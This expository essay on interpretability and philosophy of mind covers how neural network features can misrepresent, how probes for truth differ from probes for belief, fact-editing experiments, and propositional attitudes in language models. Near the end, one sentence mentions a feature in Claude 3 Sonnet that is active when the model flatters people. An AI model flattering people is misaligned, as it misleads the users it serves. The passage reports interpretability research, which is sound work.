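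A signal's downstream effects can sometimes determine whether it misrepresents something. Baker and colleagues describe a hand that grasps at empty air because an internal state had the effect that would have been appropriate if an object were there. By the same reasoning, the face signal misrepresents a socket if it makes the rest of the system behave as if a face were there.

What a feature represents can depend on how later neurons use it. Suppose that a feature $f$ has a value of 4 for both faces and sockets, and another feature $s$ has a value of 4 for sockets and 0 for faces. If the neuron that promotes the word "person" reads only $f$, the network wrongly promotes "person" for sockets. If the neuron reads $f - s$, it receives 4 for faces and 0 for sockets, so the network avoids this error. In the second case, "face-like shape" describes $f$ better than "face" does, even though $f$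 has the same values in both cases.

According to theories of structural correspondence, internal states represent things when the relations among the states match the relations among the things, as on a map. In Mistral 7B, for example, the days of the week form a circle in which neighbouring points stand for neighbouring days. But structure alone doesn't determine which point stands for which day. The circle has seven rotations, each with or without a flip, that keep the same points next to each other, so there are 14 equally good ways to match the points with the days. To know which point stands for Monday, one also has to know which inputs produce it or how it affects the model's output.

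A signal that is only on or off has hardly any structure to match. If the brain area had many states, arranged by expression and viewing angle, a socket might produce the state for a surprised face seen from the front. We could then use a structural theory to specify what the brain gets wrong about the socket.

Yetman describes a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick tested a language model's grasp of the relations between colours. The prompt contained 60 colour codes from one part of the spectrum, each paired with a name, and the model had to name codes from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. When the researchers changed all the pairs but preserved the relations between the colours, the score was 36%. With randomly shuffled pairs, it was 13%. The model therefore seems to rely on the relations between colours, although the experiment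 doesn't locate the internal states that make this possible.

| What determines the content | What the face signal represents | Is it wrong about a socket? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | Face or socket | No |
| What the signal is for | Face, if its job is to find people | Yes |
| Downstream effects | Whatever later components treat it as | Yes, if they respond as they would to a face |
| Structural correspondence | Unclear for a signal that is only on or off | Only if the signal belongs to a larger set of states |

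In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers writes that theories of content increasingly combine information with use. Information explains the content of perception well, but is less helpful for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use explains these concepts better, but often doesn't settle which of several possible contents they have. Combining the two seems sensible for features in a language model because researchers can measure both.

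### Repairing an error in a network

Harding's third criterion suggests a test. A researcher finds an input on which the network's output is wrong and uses probes to check whether the feature has the wrong value there. If so, the researcher sets it to the right value without changing other features and checks whether the output improves.

Changing one feature without changing others takes some care. Suppose a layer produces the vector (2, 1) for "waltzes". The dot product with (1, 0) is positive if the word is a verb and negative if it is a noun. The dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is positive if the word is plural.

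| Vector added | New vector | Part of speech | Plural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (2, 1) | 2 (verb) | 2 (yes) |
| (−4, 0) | (−2, 1) | −2 (noun) | −0.4 (no) |
| (−4, 3) | (−2, 4) | −2 (noun) | 2 (yes) |

Adding (−4, 0) corrects the part of speech but also turns the plural into a singular, so a change in the output could come from either edit. Adding (−4, 3) changes only the part of speech. For real networks, Harding proposes adjusting the activations in small steps, with a penalty whenever the probes for other properties change their predictions. Researchers can train probes for only some properties, so this method reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If two properties occur together so consistently that no experiment can change one without the other, she thinks there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

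Patching is a less reliable way to make the correction, because replacing the vector for "waltzes" with one from another sentence assumes that the network represented that other sentence correctly. This is uncertain when a network makes unexplained errors.

An improved output isn't enough by itself either. A researcher could make BERT accept the sentence by pushing its activations towards the answer "grammatical", regardless of how the model had interpreted "waltzes". To help rule this out, the researcher can check that a random change of the same size doesn't repair the output, and that the same correction doesn't make BERT accept sentences it wrongly rejects for other reasons.

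Sometimes the feature has the right value but the output is wrong. The fault is then probably in how later components read the feature, as with the neuron whose feature turned by 60 degrees. Baker and colleagues call such cases misuse and compare them to someone wearing prism glasses, who reaches to the wrong side of an object even though the visual system has about as much information on its location as before.

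Harding notes that research on language models has paid little explicit attention to misrepresentation. Her criterion requires only that error be possible, and some existing experiments bear on it. When Nanda and colleagues edited the Othello model to assign a disc to the wrong player, the model's moves were wrong in the corresponding way. If the same kind of edit corrected one of the rare illegal moves the model makes without intervention, that would be more direct evidence that it sometimes misrepresents the board.

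### Truth directions and belief

The possibility of error matters especially for claims that a direction shows what a language model believes. According to Williams and colleagues, two 2023 papers, one by Azaria and Mitchell and one by Burns and colleagues, reported that probes could decode from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Azaria and Mitchell described this as extracting the model's "internal belief" and titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying".

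The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann disagreed. They found that the probes had problems generalising to new statements, and argued that a state that carries information about truth is a belief only if the system uses it in a suitable way.

An invented example shows how a truth probe can fail to generalise. Suppose a layer holds two numbers for each statement about a place and a country. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 1 if the place and the country belong together and −1 if they don't, regardless of what is stated about them. A researcher trains a probe only on statements without "not" and finds the direction (0.71, 0.71).

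| Statement | True? | Activation vector | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| Paris is in Italy | No | (−1, −1) | −1.41 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| Paris is not in Italy | Yes | (1, −1) | 0 |

The probe is perfect on the kind of statement it was trained on and useless on the others, even though the layer has a direction for truth. A probe that found (0, 1) would be wrong about every statement with "not". A probe might also detect how likely a text is rather than whether it is true, since true statements often resemble common text more than false ones do.

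Marks and Tegmark responded to the criticism in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They assembled new sets of true and false statements to check generalisation, and changed the activations to test whether the models' outputs depended on the directions. They concluded that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of such statements linearly. They also found that their difference-of-means method, mass-mean probing, identified truth directions better than other linear probes.

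This work addresses both of Levinstein and Herrmann's objections, but a direction for truth is still not a direction for belief. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that false statement should have a high value along a belief direction. A low value would match the truth but not the model's belief. Researchers who train a probe on the correct answers therefore need to examine the model's mistakes. They could lower the value for the statement about Sydney and see whether the model stops giving Sydney as the capital.

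*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for a model's internal state to be belief-like. Accuracy means that the state usually matches the truth. Coherence means that its values for related statements are consistent. For instance, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Uniformity means that the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects. Use means that the state helps determine the model's output in the way a belief should.

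None of these four conditions is enough alone. A direction for "what most people would say" could be coherent and fairly accurate without being the model's own view, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* expects many structures to be roughly coherent. Uniformity matters because it would let researchers discover a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answers themselves. It is also the most debatable condition, since on some accounts of belief a believer needs no internal representations. Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four conditions as matters of degree, so a state can be more or less belief-like.

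The probe that Lampinen and colleagues trained on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt gives mixed results by these criteria. It reversed on questions about chakras but not on general ones, which counts against both accuracy and uniformity. The model's answers about chakras also changed, so the direction may be closely connected with the model's output, even if "belief" is the wrong word for it.

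Experiments that edit facts inside a model raise similar doubts about uniformity. Chalmers describes an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who altered a middle layer of a language model so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to travel to Rome, but when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would usually give both responses.

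### Properties, propositions and attitudes

"Paris is in France" is a proposition, something that can be true or false. "Paris" and "in France" are parts of it. Chalmers argues that most work on features finds such parts, which he calls concepts, and that finding them isn't enough to know what a model thinks. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

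A sparse autoencoder can't solve this by learning one direction for every proposition. With 1,000 people and 200 countries, there are 200,000 propositions about who lives where, but only 1,200 people and countries. A network would do better to represent the people and countries separately and combine them. A list of active features then leaves out how they are combined. For example, the same four features, for Greg, Ana, Italy and Peru, are active for "Greg lives in Italy and Ana lives in Peru" and "Greg lives in Peru and Ana lives in Italy".

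Chalmers cites work by Feng and colleagues from 2024 on how models keep track of such pairs. The activation vectors for a name and its country have similar values in a particular subspace. In a simplified form, with two binding vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$, the first sentence would produce

$$v_{\text{Greg}} + b_1, \quad v_{\text{Italy}} + b_1, \quad v_{\text{Ana}} + b_2, \quad v_{\text{Peru}} + b_2$$

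at the four tokens. In the second sentence, Italy and Peru would exchange their binding vectors. Feng and colleagues used one probe for names, another for countries and a third for the binding, and could then list the propositions. The method works only for kinds of proposition that the researchers have chosen in advance.

Some single features seem to have propositions as their content. In the Othello model, a feature for one tile can have the content "the disc on e4 is mine", which is true or false of the current board. Chalmers considers the interventions on such features good evidence that the model has an attitude whose content is the state of the board.

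An attitude is a way of relating to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument. A system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one whose goal is to start a war, although the same proposition is involved. Chalmers uses a wider category, "generalised propositional attitudes", to avoid disputes about whether machines have minds. Even a thermostat can have these attitudes, since it can represent one temperature and aim at another.

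A high value along a truth direction, which separates statements the model accepts from those it rejects, may indicate belief, but it might also occur when the model is only supposing something or answering in character. To tell these apart, researchers would have to follow the value's effects beyond the next answer. A supposition should stop affecting the model's answers once it ends, while a belief should continue to affect them. Goals are even harder to identify, because a probe for a goal needs examples in which researchers already know the model's goal. Chalmers also warns against treating every feature as a concept. The sparse autoencoder unit for sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model flatters someone, but a model, like a person, can flatter people without having a concept of flattery.
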